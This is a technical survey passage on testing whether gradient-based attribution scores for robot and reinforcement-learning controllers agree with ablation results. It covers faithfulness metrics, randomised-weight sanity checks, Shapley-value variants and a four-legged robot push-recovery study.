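Recorded states can hide a dependence in another way. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained controllers for simulated arms on human demonstrations of two tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and moving a can, with noise added to the reading of the object's position. The demonstrators had steered the arm towards the object, so the arm's position also indicated where the object was. The controllers learned to rely on the arm's position and discount the noisy reading.

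Malili measured the gradient at recorded states by moving the object reading 5 millimetres each way. On the can task, one kind of controller responded about a quarter as strongly when trained with 12 millimetres of noise as when trained without noise. Judging by this number alone, one would expect a faulty object sensor to do little harm.

For the whole-run test, Malili shifted the reading by 10 millimetres throughout and measured how far the point where the gripper closed moved. In all 15 controllers that met the study's conditions for a fair comparison, it moved farther than expected from the gradient at recorded states. In eight of them, it moved at least 80 percent as far as it did with a controller trained without noise. The controller drives the arm during a run, so the arm's position reflects the earlier wrong readings instead of correcting them.

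The controllers with the lowest gradients at recorded states, which made them look least sensitive, also failed most often. With perfect readings, the diffusion policies, which produce movements by refining random noise, succeeded on the can task 100 percent of the time when trained without added noise, and 88, 65 and 22 percent of the time when trained with 6, 12 and 24 millimetres of it.

Malili then used this relation to predict how well new controllers would do before running them. For training noise of 9 and 18 millimetres, the predicted success rates were 76.0 and 40.2 percent, and the measured rates were 75.8 and 37.5 percent. So a measurement at recorded states can be used to forecast outcomes, provided that rollouts of similar controllers have already shown how the two are related. However, the training noise alone predicted success equally well, and the relation was weak in a simpler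 type of network.

*Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports a more extreme case, comparing a vision-language-action model with a version that did not receive the state of its arm. On recorded demonstrations the two were about equally accurate (error ratio between 0.93 and 1.03), because the camera images revealed most of the arm's position. In closed loop, the version without the arm state failed.

The version without the arm state could have failed because of early mistakes that no controller could repair. To check, the researchers saved the exact situation in failed runs just before or at the grasp and restarted from there. The full model completed the task in 94.4 and 91.7 percent of these restarts, and the version without the arm state in 5.6 percent. The same technique would suit a walking robot in a simulator, where restoring a disabled signal halfway through a fall would show whether the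 robot could still have recovered.

### A humanoid measured both ways

In September 2026 Guan and colleagues published both measurements for their simulated humanoid. They ran the intact controller on seven terrains at three speeds and saved its inputs and memory once a second, which gave 252 states. At each state they reran the network with six substitutions and noted the largest change among its 15 outputs, which set the joints' target angles. A change of 4 in an output moves its target angle by 1 radian.

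| Substitution | Median change in output | Effect on whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three artificial depth patterns | 0 at every state | Not run |
| Depth branch's memory set to zero | 0 at every state | Not run |
| All body and command inputs set to zero | 1.507 | Not run |
| Motor memory set to zero | 2.436 | Success fell from 19 of 21 to 0 of 21 |

The figure for motor memory excludes the 21 starting states, where the memory is zero. It corresponds to moving a joint's target by about 35 degrees, so resetting the memory for a whole run would probably make the controller perform much worse.

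The success counts understate the difference between the intact and reset robots, since neither failure of the intact robot was a confirmed fall. In one, it stayed upright on the stairs but covered 1.77 metres instead of the required 2.52, and in the other it walked off the edge of the mapped terrain after 11.7 seconds. The success criterion also allowed large steering errors. One run counted as a success although the robot finished 3.17 metres to the side, so an ablation that ruined only the robot's steering might not have lowered the success rate.

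The table ranks motor memory above the body and command inputs by effect on actions. Guan and colleagues applied only the memory reset throughout complete runs, so their study cannot show whether ranking by effect on outcome would give the same order. The depth result is stronger evidence about outcome, because the depth branch's output was zero at all 37,785 steps of the intact runs. But those runs used a constant artificial depth image, so they cannot show what the branch would do with a working depth camera.

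### Importance for actions against loss of return

Comparing the two measurements properly requires an outcome for every signal. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues made this comparison for six simulated tasks in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They computed SHAP values for the actions at 1,000 recorded states per task. For each signal, they averaged the size of its SHAP values for each motor command, divided by how much that command normally varied, and then averaged the results over the motors. They then held one signal at a time at its mean for 100 runs and recorded the return.

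| Task | Input signals | Correlation between importance and return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Four-legged ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Running cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

A correlation near −1 means that hiding the signals with high scores did the most damage. The scores predicted the damage well for the swimmer and the lander, though each of those correlations is based on only eight signals. The pattern had many exceptions for the walker, ant and cheetah. The scores were useless for the hopper, because hiding any signal cut the return drastically.

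Engelhardt and colleagues watched runs in which hiding a low-scoring signal had been disastrous. In every one, the robot had fallen over or left the range of states the simulator accepts. An ant that lands on its back collects little further reward, however small the error that tipped it over, whereas the swimmer cannot fall. The researchers therefore suggest that scores for actions are least reliable where failure is sudden and irreversible, but six tasks with one trained controller each are too few to establish that. A legged robot is more like the hopper than the swimmer, so low scores for its signals deserve particular suspicion.

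The average return can also be misleading. When the angle of the swimmer's front segment was hidden, some runs went very well and others came to a standstill, with few in between, so the average described hardly any of them. The controller still received the segment's turning speed, but that is zero at both ends of the swing and so does not indicate which side the segment is on. Plotting the return of each run makes this kind of split obvious.

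SHAP is not a gradient method, so these correlations do not measure the accuracy of gradient-times-input. They are still relevant to it because both methods explain the action, and even a perfect explanation of the action would leave out the action's effect on the body.

### Explaining actions, outcomes and predictions

Shapley values can explain an outcome as well as an action. The experimenter reveals the signals to the controller one at a time in random order and credits each signal with the average change it makes. If $v(C)$ is the result when the controller knows only the signals in the set $C$, signal $i$ receives

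$$\phi_i = \text{average over all orders of } \big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

where $C$ contains the signals revealed before $i$. What the credit means depends entirely on the choice of $v$. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three choices: the action, the return the controller actually achieves, and a prediction of that return.

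One of their examples is a car that follows road signs and guesses when it cannot see the arrow on a sign. It earns 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each turn. At the first junction, the arrow points right, but both roads are equally long. Seeing the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so the arrow gets a credit of 0.5 for the action. The return is 8 either way, so the arrow gets no credit for the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The return is 9 with the arrow and 4 on average without it, so the arrow gets a credit of 5 for the outcome.

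Many controllers train alongside a second network that estimates the future return, so it is easy to confuse explaining that prediction with explaining the outcome. Earlier studies applied SHAP to such estimates. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the problem with noughts and crosses. Perfect play always ends in a draw, so the expected return is the same in every position and no square gets any credit for predicting it. But the player has to see the opponent's two marks in a row to block the third, and these squares get the most credit for the outcome. On a walking robot, a large tilt could predict a fall even if the controller ignored its tilt sensor, so a high attribution score for the second network's estimate is no evidence that the controller uses a signal.

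In the outcome version, Beechey and colleagues isolate one state by hiding signals only when the controller visits that state. A board game position can recur, but a walking robot almost never has exactly the same readings twice, so the method would hide a signal for a single step. In the feedback example, hiding $x$ for one step moves the deviation from 0.1 to 0.105 instead of 0.095, and after 100 steps it is about 0.0006 either way. The signal would get almost no credit, although the robot falls if it loses that signal permanently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also defines a global version that removes signals across states, which is closer to what happens when a sensor breaks.

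The other obstacle is the amount of computation. With $n$ signals there are $2^n$ sets to consider, and the outcome for each requires an estimate of the return that the partly blinded controller would achieve. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to predict the Shapley values instead. In a code-breaking game with eight signals and 53 states, small enough to compute the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. The networks that explain actions also trained reliably in games with up to 36 signals, but there they had no exact values to check against. They tested only controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions, and they name continuous states as a remaining difficulty, so a walking robot with 176 signals and 12 torques is well outside what they have demonstrated.

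### Credit for each phase of a run

An experimenter can also hide a signal for one phase of the task, rather than for a single step or a whole run. IMPACT-VLA, the method of Kim and Park, does this for four inputs: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the state of the arm and the written instruction. It divides one successful run into three to six phases at points where the movement changes. Each input in each phase is a block, so a run with five phases has 20 blocks.

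Kim and Park then started from a run in which they had replaced the camera images and the arm state with averages and the instruction with an empty text. They restored the blocks in random order, rerunning the task from the beginning after each one and recording whether the robot succeeded. The inputs in each run depended on where the robot had moved, so later readings reflected the consequences of earlier replacements. Kim and Park used 128 orders, which takes 2,688 runs for 20 blocks. Testing every possible set of blocks would take over a million runs.

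In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between neighbouring phases. In tasks that depended on spatial relations, for example, the wrist camera contributed most early and the state of the arm mattered more later. Ablating the wrist camera for the entire run would have hidden this change.

To test the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the top one to five blocks and measured the loss of success. Summarised over these replacements, the loss was 0.81 for IMPACT-VLA, 0.67 for a ranking by immediate change in action and 0.28 for a random ranking. The ranking by change in action was much better than chance, but it missed some inputs that success depended on. The test favours IMPACT-VLA, which builds its ranking from the same kind of replacement and the same measure of success.

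A simpler closed-loop ranking scored 0.78, with no clear difference from IMPACT-VLA. It replaces one block at a time in otherwise normal runs, so it needs one ablated condition per block instead of thousands of combinations. For finding only which inputs the robot cannot do without, rerunning the task seems to matter more than averaging over combinations. Averaging over combinations did help in the reverse test, which kept only the top blocks and replaced everything else, although success in that test was low under every ranking.

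Reruns also show how later inputs compensate for earlier losses. Among pairs of blocks that could partly replace each other, restoring the later block raised success by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier one was intact and by 8.2 points when it was missing. Kim and Park examined 29 such pairs in which losing the earlier input had pushed the arm off its original path. In 81 percent of these cases, the later input helped the arm complete the task, usually without bringing it back. The average distance from the original path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres.

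Among pairs chosen because their members hardly affected each other, the arm moved back towards its original path in half the cases. A return to the path is therefore poor evidence that a particular input rescued the task, and a lasting change in path is poor evidence that the task failed. These figures come from a single controller. The phases of each task come from one successful run, so another might divide the task and assign credit differently.

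## Comparing the scores with the ablation results

A gradient score and an ablation result can be compared only if they describe the same change to the same output. Many apparent disagreements come from comparing different quantities, so the analyst has to match the change and the output before measuring how closely the two results agree.

### Matching the two sides

Both calculations should use the same output $F$, such as one hip torque before clipping, and the same recorded moments with the same stored memory. They also need the same replacement value. If the ablation sets signal $i$ to $r_i$, the score to compare it with is

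$$A_i = (x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i},$$

and the measured effect is

$$\Delta_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = r_i).$$

With the signals' averages as reference values (0.45 for speed and zero for roll), the scores for the two-signal controller were 0.031 for speed and 0.061 for roll. Replacing each signal with its average in an ablation changed the command by 0.033 for speed and 0.072 for roll, so both methods rank roll above speed. Ordinary gradient-times-input ranks speed first, with a score of 0.305, about nine times the effect measured by ablation. This disagreement comes entirely from the reference value for speed, which is zero in gradient-times-input and 0.45 in the ablation.

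Cai, Ardoin and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that using a replacement that differs from the baseline can bias an evaluation, because most attribution scores are meaningful only relative to their baseline. An analyst who wants a more realistic replacement than zero should therefore recompute the scores with that replacement as the baseline. With random replacements, this means computing $A_i$ for every draw and averaging the scores and the ablation results over the same draws.

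When the replacement $r_i$ is the mean, the difference $x_i - r_i$ averages to about zero over time. Positive and negative scores then largely cancel in a time average, and the remainder may be little more than sampling error. Comparing the scores with the ablation results at each moment avoids this, as does averaging the absolute values of both.

If the ablation lasts for a whole run, no formula matches the attribution scores to the ablation results. The analyst can still test whether the average of $|A_i|$ over intact runs predicts which ablations do the most damage.

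### Choosing the measure in advance

The analyst should choose the signals, the replacements and the measure of agreement before looking at any results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes some of these choices part of its definition of a faithful attribution, which must predict the effects of a named set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. A walking controller would meet that condition if its training included sensor failures.

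The choice of measure can determine which attribution scores better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One measure removes the signals that an attribution ranks highest and gives a higher score the more the output drops. Another keeps only those signals and gives a higher score the less the output drops.

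Removing the top-ranked signals and keeping only those signals can rank two attributions differently. Suppose a command is $\min(1, a + b) + 0.3c$, all three signals are 1, and ablation replaces a signal with zero. One attribution ranks $a$ and $b$ highest, and another ranks $a$ and $c$ highest. Removing $a$ and $b$ lowers the command from 1.3 to 0.3, while removing $a$ and $c$ lowers it only to 1.0, so the first attribution scores better on removal. Keeping only $a$ and $b$ gives 1.0, while keeping only $a$ and $c$ gives the full 1.3, so the second scores better when only the top signals are kept.

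Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers have to justify their choice of measure by how the explanation will be used. The removal test suits an engineer who wants to know which sensor failures would be dangerous, while the keeping test suits one who wants to build the robot with fewer sensors.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose an analyst scores five signals (v, r, p, q and y), then disables each one for whole runs and records the drop in success rate.

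| Signal | Score | Loss of success | Rank by score | Rank by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| r | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 |
| p | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| q | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4 | 5 |
| y | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5 | 4 |

**Rank correlation** compares the two orders. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between signal $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of signals. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Here four signals are one place out, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. The formula takes no account of size. Swapping r and p costs as much as swapping q and y, although only r and p differ enough to affect a decision.

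**Overlap of the top few** measures agreement on the highest-ranked signals, but the result depends on the cut-off. The top-two lists share only v, while the top-three lists contain the same signals. Two random orders of five signals would share at least one of their top two 70 percent of the time, so an overlap needs to be compared with chance.

**Sign agreement** is the share of signals for which $A_i$ and $\Delta_i$ have the same sign. It is most useful for changes in action and should exclude effects too small to have a reliable sign. The chance level can differ from 50 percent. If nine effects in ten are positive, a score that is always positive reaches 90 percent agreement.

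An attribution method can estimate the size of a feature's effect correctly but get its sign wrong. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient methods predicted signs poorly in a large image network, although they did better in simpler networks. The sign can also depend on whether the target is an answer's raw score or its probability. Cai and colleagues point out that a feature can raise a network's raw score for one answer but still lower that answer's probability by raising the scores of other answers more.

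**A deletion curve** plots performance as the analyst disables signals cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring one. If the scores rank the signals well, the curve falls early. Disabling enough signals ruins the controller in any order, so the analyst has to compare the curve with those from random orders. In the five-signal example, removing v alone lowers the success rate by 0.90, so the curve can fall little further once v is disabled.

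Comparing two deletion curves task by task is more sensitive than comparing their averages. For the robot arm that Kim and Park studied, the confidence interval was 0.746 to 0.861 for their own ranking and 0.548 to 0.777 for the ranking by immediate change in action. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference excludes zero.

Attribution methods can perform equally well on a deletion test and still give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested neural networks that plan delivery routes by repeatedly choosing the next stop. Altering only the stop with the highest attribution score changed the network's choice in about half of all steps. This share varied by at most 0.02 between plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but the methods differed on which group of features mattered most.

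**Sensitivity-n**, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, tests sets of signals. A method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ signals,

$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i = F(x) - F(x_S),$$

where $x_S$ is the input with the signals in $S$ replaced. With $n = 1$ this is a single ablation, and with all signals it is completeness. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. In practice, they drew 100 random sets of each size and correlated the two sides.

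Single ablation did best for small sets of features and got steadily worse as the sets grew, while integrated gradients better captured the joint effect of many features. In one handwritten digit, deleting pixels in the order given by single ablation lowered the output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels. After that, the order given by integrated gradients lowered it more.

The correlation does not detect errors of overall scale, since multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. It can also fail to detect signals that substitute for each other, because a random set of ten from the 176 signals contains a given pair only about once in 340 draws.

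**Infidelity** does measure errors of scale. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as the average squared gap between the predicted and the measured change. For scores that already include the replacement, it is

$$\text{average over } S \text{ of } \Big[\sum_{i \in S} A_i - \big(F(x) - F(x_S)\big)\Big]^2.$$

For the two-signal controller with a replacement value of zero, the possible ablations are speed alone, roll alone and both. Averaged equally over the three, infidelity is 0.110 for gradient-times-input and 0.003 for integrated gradients, even though both methods rank speed first and so have a perfect rank correlation with the single ablations. If the analyst tests only roll, gradient-times-input has the lower infidelity, at 0.0001 compared with 0.0045. A few large effects can dominate the average. Infidelity is also in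 squared units of the output, so comparing different motors requires normalising their commands first.

### How many signals, runs and controllers

Five signals are too few to show whether the scores work. The scores' ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the ablation order, but 8 of the 120 ways to order five signals do at least as well, so a random ranking would match it 6.7 percent of the time. If q's loss had been slightly larger than y's, the correlation would have been 0.9, which 5 of the 120 orders (4.2 percent) reach. The losses for q and y differ by only one run in 100, so one or two falls could move the result across the conventional 5 percent threshold.

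Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) had a similar problem in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* and labelled their first result underpowered. They trained small classifiers to detect positive film reviews from the sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small, a language model. They scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's output, then amplified the features one at a time inside the language model and measured how the probability of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful".

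With 20 randomly chosen features and a nonlinear classifier, the rank correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was −0.30 for SHAP, −0.23 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for the single-point gradient score. With all 116 features that passed the filter, the correlations were 0.21, 0.15 and 0.20, so the sign changed for SHAP and integrated gradients. In ten random draws of 20 features, SHAP's correlation averaged 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single draw could easily be misleading.

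If scores and effects are unrelated, 95 percent of correlations fall between about −0.44 and 0.44 with 20 signals, and between −0.18 and 0.18 with 116. The usual significance test would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about one time in four with 20 signals and nine times in ten with 116.

Selecting signals by their scores also distorts the comparison. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used the 20 features with the largest SHAP scores instead of a random 20, the correlation rose to 0.47. Testing many combinations also produces false positives. Their tables report more than 30 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and two were significant at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance would produce.

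The scores described only the last word of each review, but the intervention changed the feature at every word. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed it at the last word only, the correlations for SHAP and integrated gradients rose to 0.28 and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The scores still explained the classifier, while the interventions measured the language model. This mismatch was deliberate, but it means that a low correlation is not due to the attributions alone.

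Their linear classifier shows the problem with averaging signed scores. Each feature's average score equals its weight times the difference between its means in the test and reference reviews. Both sets were random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is close to arbitrary. This probably explains why the averaged scores failed to predict the direction of the effects, with a correlation of −0.05, whereas the weights alone had a correlation of 0.41.

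The scores from the three attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods cannot replace an ablation. For the nonlinear classifier, the correlations between methods were 0.42 to 0.80.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also checked whether their procedure could detect a known effect. When they added a short clause containing a sentiment word to neutral reviews, the scores ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. When they deleted a sentiment word instead, the figure was 52 percent. The same check on a robot controller could start with one signal that the controller certainly uses and one that its wiring makes irrelevant. If the comparison does not distinguish these two, a low correlation for the other signals means little.

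Repeating the ablations with new random seeds shows how reliable the losses are. The analyst can split the runs in half, rank the signals by loss in each half, and correlate the two rankings. If they correlate at 0.7, even a perfect attribution score would correlate with either half at only about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7). Extra time steps from the same run add little information because neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

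Extra runs of one controller cannot show whether the scores would work on another, because retraining from a new seed can produce a controller that relies on different signals. It is best to compute the correlation separately for each controller and then look at the spread. A random order of five signals has a 1/15 chance of reaching a correlation of at least 0.8, so the chance that three independent random orders all do so is 1/3,375.

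That calculation is too generous if something other than learning produces the agreement. For example, a signal with large values may score highly in every controller and also happen to matter in every one. Scores computed with random weights show how much agreement can come from signal size alone.

### When the test favours the score

Some agreement between gradient scores and single ablations is automatic. As the replacement moves closer to the actual reading, $A_i$ and $\Delta_i$ converge for any smooth controller, because both measure the same local slope. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the choice of perturbations can determine which score has the lowest infidelity. It is the gradient when every test makes a tiny change to one signal, single ablation when every test zeroes one signal, and the Shapley value when the tests zero random sets of signals with a certain weighting.

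Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, encountered this circularity when they tested conductance, their method for measuring how much of an integrated-gradients attribution passes through a hidden unit. They ablated filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) one at a time in an image network and a text network. Gradient times activation, the hidden-unit version of gradient-times-input, had correlations of 0.92 and 0.99 with the ablation effects, while conductance had correlations of 0.79 and 0.88. Dhamdhere et al. attributed the higher correlations partly to the test, because ablating filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with a single large step.

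They had a reason to favor that explanation, since their own method came second, but the mathematics supports it. In another test, they picked the five filters with the highest scores for each class of images and trained a simple classifier on them. Accuracy was 69 percent with conductance and 57 percent with gradient times activation. That test avoids the circularity but measures something different, because a filter can carry information about a class without contributing much to the original network's output.

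Correlations of 0.92 and 0.99 are good results for an analyst who only wants to predict single ablations quickly. They are circular only as evidence that the scores will also predict something else, such as the effect of losing a whole sensor group. A more demanding check, which the scores could realistically fail, would test groups, realistic replacements far from the current reading, and complete runs.

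### Scores from a controller with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a check that needs no ablation. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, recomputes the scores on the same inputs and compares them with the originals. If the scores hardly change, they cannot describe what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output. Plain gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same picture however many layers were random. For gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the signed scores and the original ones fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of their absolute values stayed high.

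The absolute values persist because both methods multiply by the input. A robot signal with a typical value of 10 will usually get a larger score than one with a typical value of 0.1, whatever the weights. Signed scores are therefore a fairer test than absolute ones, and normalising the signals first also helps.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the randomisation check to rank methods. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored badly on it but clearly beat the gradient methods when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the change in output. Binder and colleagues gave two reasons. First, pure noise scores extremely well because two random maps have nothing in common, so the check favours noisy gradients. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour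 intact. An input that has no effect on the lower layers stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do, and skip connections carry information past the randomised weights unchanged.

They suggest using the check only as a pass-or-fail test, with signed scores. They also suggest leaving out inputs that the unchanged layers ignore, and subtracting the part of the score that travels through skip connections. With a small controller, randomising every layer at once is simpler and avoids the problem of unchanged lower layers, though scores that are only noise will still pass the check.

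Scores that involve random sampling should also be computed twice on the intact model, to show how much they vary without any change in weights. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) did this. Scores based on removing features passed the check, including in a small network trained on a table of wine measurements. Sarpong and Commey call the check necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

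*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* used random weights differently, repeating its ablation test on untrained route planners. In one design, altering the top-scoring stop changed the choice in 47 percent of steps with trained weights and 27 percent with random ones. The log-probability of the chosen stop fell by 6.18 with trained weights and 0.01 with random ones. This difference in log-probability is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because an untrained planner probably doesn't give any stop a much higher probability than the others to begin with.

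### Saliency maps on Atari agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) presents what it describes as the first computational benchmark of saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents. It compares five methods on four games, using 1,000 states from each. All five methods build their maps by altering the image, so the benchmark does not cover gradient scores.

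Randomising the output layer hardly changed the maps from one method designed for game-playing agents. The method measured the combined change in the values of all possible actions. When it measured only the change in the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. For a robot, this supports scoring a single motor command rather than the overall change across all motors.

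Their main test was an insertion curve, the reverse of deletion. They covered the whole image and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the total, starting with the pixels that had the highest scores. They left out deletion curves because deleting pixels was too similar to how the methods had made their maps. The table gives the average area under the insertion curve in Pac-Man. A larger area is better.

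| Map | Test image covered in black | Test image covered in random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Made by covering patches in black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Made by covering patches in grey | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each map was excellent under one kind of covering but worse than random scores under the other. The test avoided deletion but was still circular, because the colour used to make the map largely determined the result. In two of the games, random scores did better than all five methods on one version of the test.

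The best method also depended on what it had to explain. The agents' outputs combine how promising the situation is with how much better one action is than the others. Covering patches of the input worked best for explaining how promising the situation is, while a method that isolates effects on the chosen action worked best for explaining the choice of action. In the Pac-Man attribution maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, the other methods often highlighted the displayed game score, which helps to predict future reward but is not needed to choose a move.

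### Tracing a disagreement

When a score and a single ablation disagree about an action, the analyst can move the signal from its reading to its replacement in about ten steps and plot the output. The ablation effect reflects the average slope along this path, while the score reflects only the slope at the start, so the plot shows where the slope changes enough to make them disagree. A flat start followed by a steep fall means saturation, and a curve that reverses direction explains why the score and the ablation effect have opposite signs.

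When the ablation covers whole runs, the change in action is the first thing to measure. In the five-signal example, p ranks third by score, but ablating it lowers the success rate by 0.70. If replacing p for one step changes the action as little as its score predicts, the gradient is correct and feedback through the robot's body turns the small change into falls. If the action changes much more than predicted, the score is wrong.

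| Disagreement | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High score, no effect on the action | The score and the ablation use different replacement values | Recompute the score as gradient times (value − replacement) |
| | The gradient is unusually steep at this exact reading | Plot the output between reading and replacement, and repeat at neighbouring steps |
| High score, action changes, outcome does not | Feedback or another signal makes up for the loss | Ablate related signals together, and repeat the runs with pushes |
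| Low score, large effect on the action | Saturation, or routes that cancel | Compute integrated gradients and score the hidden units |
| | The replacement is an impossible reading | Repeat with values from another run |
| Low score, small effect on the action, large effect on the outcome | Small errors grow or add up through the loop | Disable the signal for shorter periods and track how the robot's path changes |
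| Opposite sign | One side subtracts in the wrong order, or the targets differ | Check both on a linear function with known weights |
| | The output rises and then falls between reading and replacement | Plot the output along that path |
| | The effect is too small to have a reliable sign | Repeat with new seeds and more states |

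## A full check on a walking robot that is pushed sideways

Rush and colleagues carried out both halves of the check on their four-legged robot. They scored input signals and internal units by how much each contributed to one motor torque that helps the robot catch itself after a push. Then they disabled signals and units and counted how many robots stayed up. The scores identified important units close to the motors but missed most of the memory cells that recovery depended on.

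### The push

The robot is a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged machine whose controller has 176 input signals, a 128-cell LSTM and 12 output torques. In the test, it walks on flat ground with a commanded speed of 2 metres per second. A sideways force of 3.5 times its body weight then acts on its centre of mass for 80 milliseconds, or four control steps. That push would give a freely floating body 2.7 metres per second of sideways speed. The outcome is the recovery rate, the share of robots that regain their balance and keep walking.

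Rush and colleagues trained four versions of the controller, on flat ground or mixed terrain and with or without random pushes. They applied the test push at different moments in the stride and averaged the results. The version trained on mixed terrain with pushes recovered 54.1 percent of the time, the one trained on mixed terrain without pushes recovered 3.6 percent of the time, and the other two never recovered. They used the most robust version for the ablations.

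The training pushes never exceeded 0.24 times body weight in any one direction, so Rush and colleagues credit the terrain training for most of the robot's ability to recover. But comparing forces alone overstates the gap between training and test. A training push lasted about a second on average, so at full strength it delivered an impulse of 0.24 body-weight seconds. The test push delivered 0.28 body-weight seconds, though far more suddenly.

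Recovery depends heavily on the timing of the push. The robust controller recovers 98 percent of the time if the push comes just as the left front and right hind feet land. In one example, the rate dropped to 5 percent when the push came 200 milliseconds later, about half a stride. Rush and colleagues ran the ablations at the favourable moment, so almost every fall was due to the ablation. However, the results may not hold for pushes at other moments, and the high baseline left almost no room for an ablation to improve recovery.

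This sensitivity could also distort the results for memory units. In a separate experiment, Rush and colleagues nudged the controller's memory in the direction its activity was already moving, and the timing of the gait stayed shifted afterwards. If an ablation shifts the stride in the same way, the robot may fall because a push at a fixed time came at a worse moment in its stride, even if the disabled unit has no role in recovery. Triggering each push by that robot's own footfall prevents this. Rush and colleagues define the push by footfall, but they do not say whether they timed it separately for each ablated robot.

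### Scores for one hip

When the robust controller recovers, the robot's right hind leg swings to the right and lands wide of the body, and the hip reaches 150 degrees. With the controller trained on terrain alone, the hip stops at around 100 degrees, and the robot puts its foot down but keeps rolling until it lies on its side. The robust controller also produces a much larger peak torque at that hip, so Rush and colleagues chose this torque as the target for their scores.

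They computed gradient-times-input for the sensor signals throughout the recovery and plotted the scores against time. Sideways speed contributed strongly to the first burst of torque, and roll contributed later. This order is physically plausible, since the push gives the body sideways speed before it has time to tip over. Their ablations could not show this order because they disabled each signal for the whole trial.

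The size of the sideways-speed score is harder to interpret. Sideways speed is close to zero in straight walking and jumps when the robot is pushed, so even a modest gradient would give it a large score. Recomputing the scores with random weights in the controller would show how much of the ranking comes from signal size alone.

### Disabling the inputs

Rush and colleagues then disabled signals from the start of each trial, once during ordinary walking and once with the push. They disabled most signals one at a time, but disabled the joint positions, the joint speeds and the depth readings each as a group. The table lists the results from most to least damaging. A dash means they recorded no change in walking and did not describe the result in the text.

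| Disabled signal | Replacement | Ordinary walking | Recovery rate after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed | 0 | More sideways drift | 0.00 |
| 12 joint positions | Mean | – | 0.00 |
| Roll rate | 0 | No visible change | 0.12 |
| Roll | 0 | No visible change | 0.55 |
| 140 depth readings | Mean | – | 0.60 |
| Forward-speed command | 0 | Stops | 0.68 |
| Vertical speed | 0 | No visible change | 0.75 |
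| Forward speed | 0 | Speeds up | 0.78 |
| 12 joint speeds | Mean | – | 0.79 |
| Pitch | 0 | No visible change | 0.98 |
| Pitch rate | 0 | No visible change | 0.99 |
| Turning rate | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| Vertical part of the gravity direction | −1 | More turning | 1.00 |
| Sideways-speed command | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| Turning command | 0 | – | 1.00 |

Rush and colleagues describe the scores as consistent with these results. Sideways speed had a high score, and no robot recovered without it. Roll had a high score later in the recovery, and disabling it cut the recovery rate almost in half.

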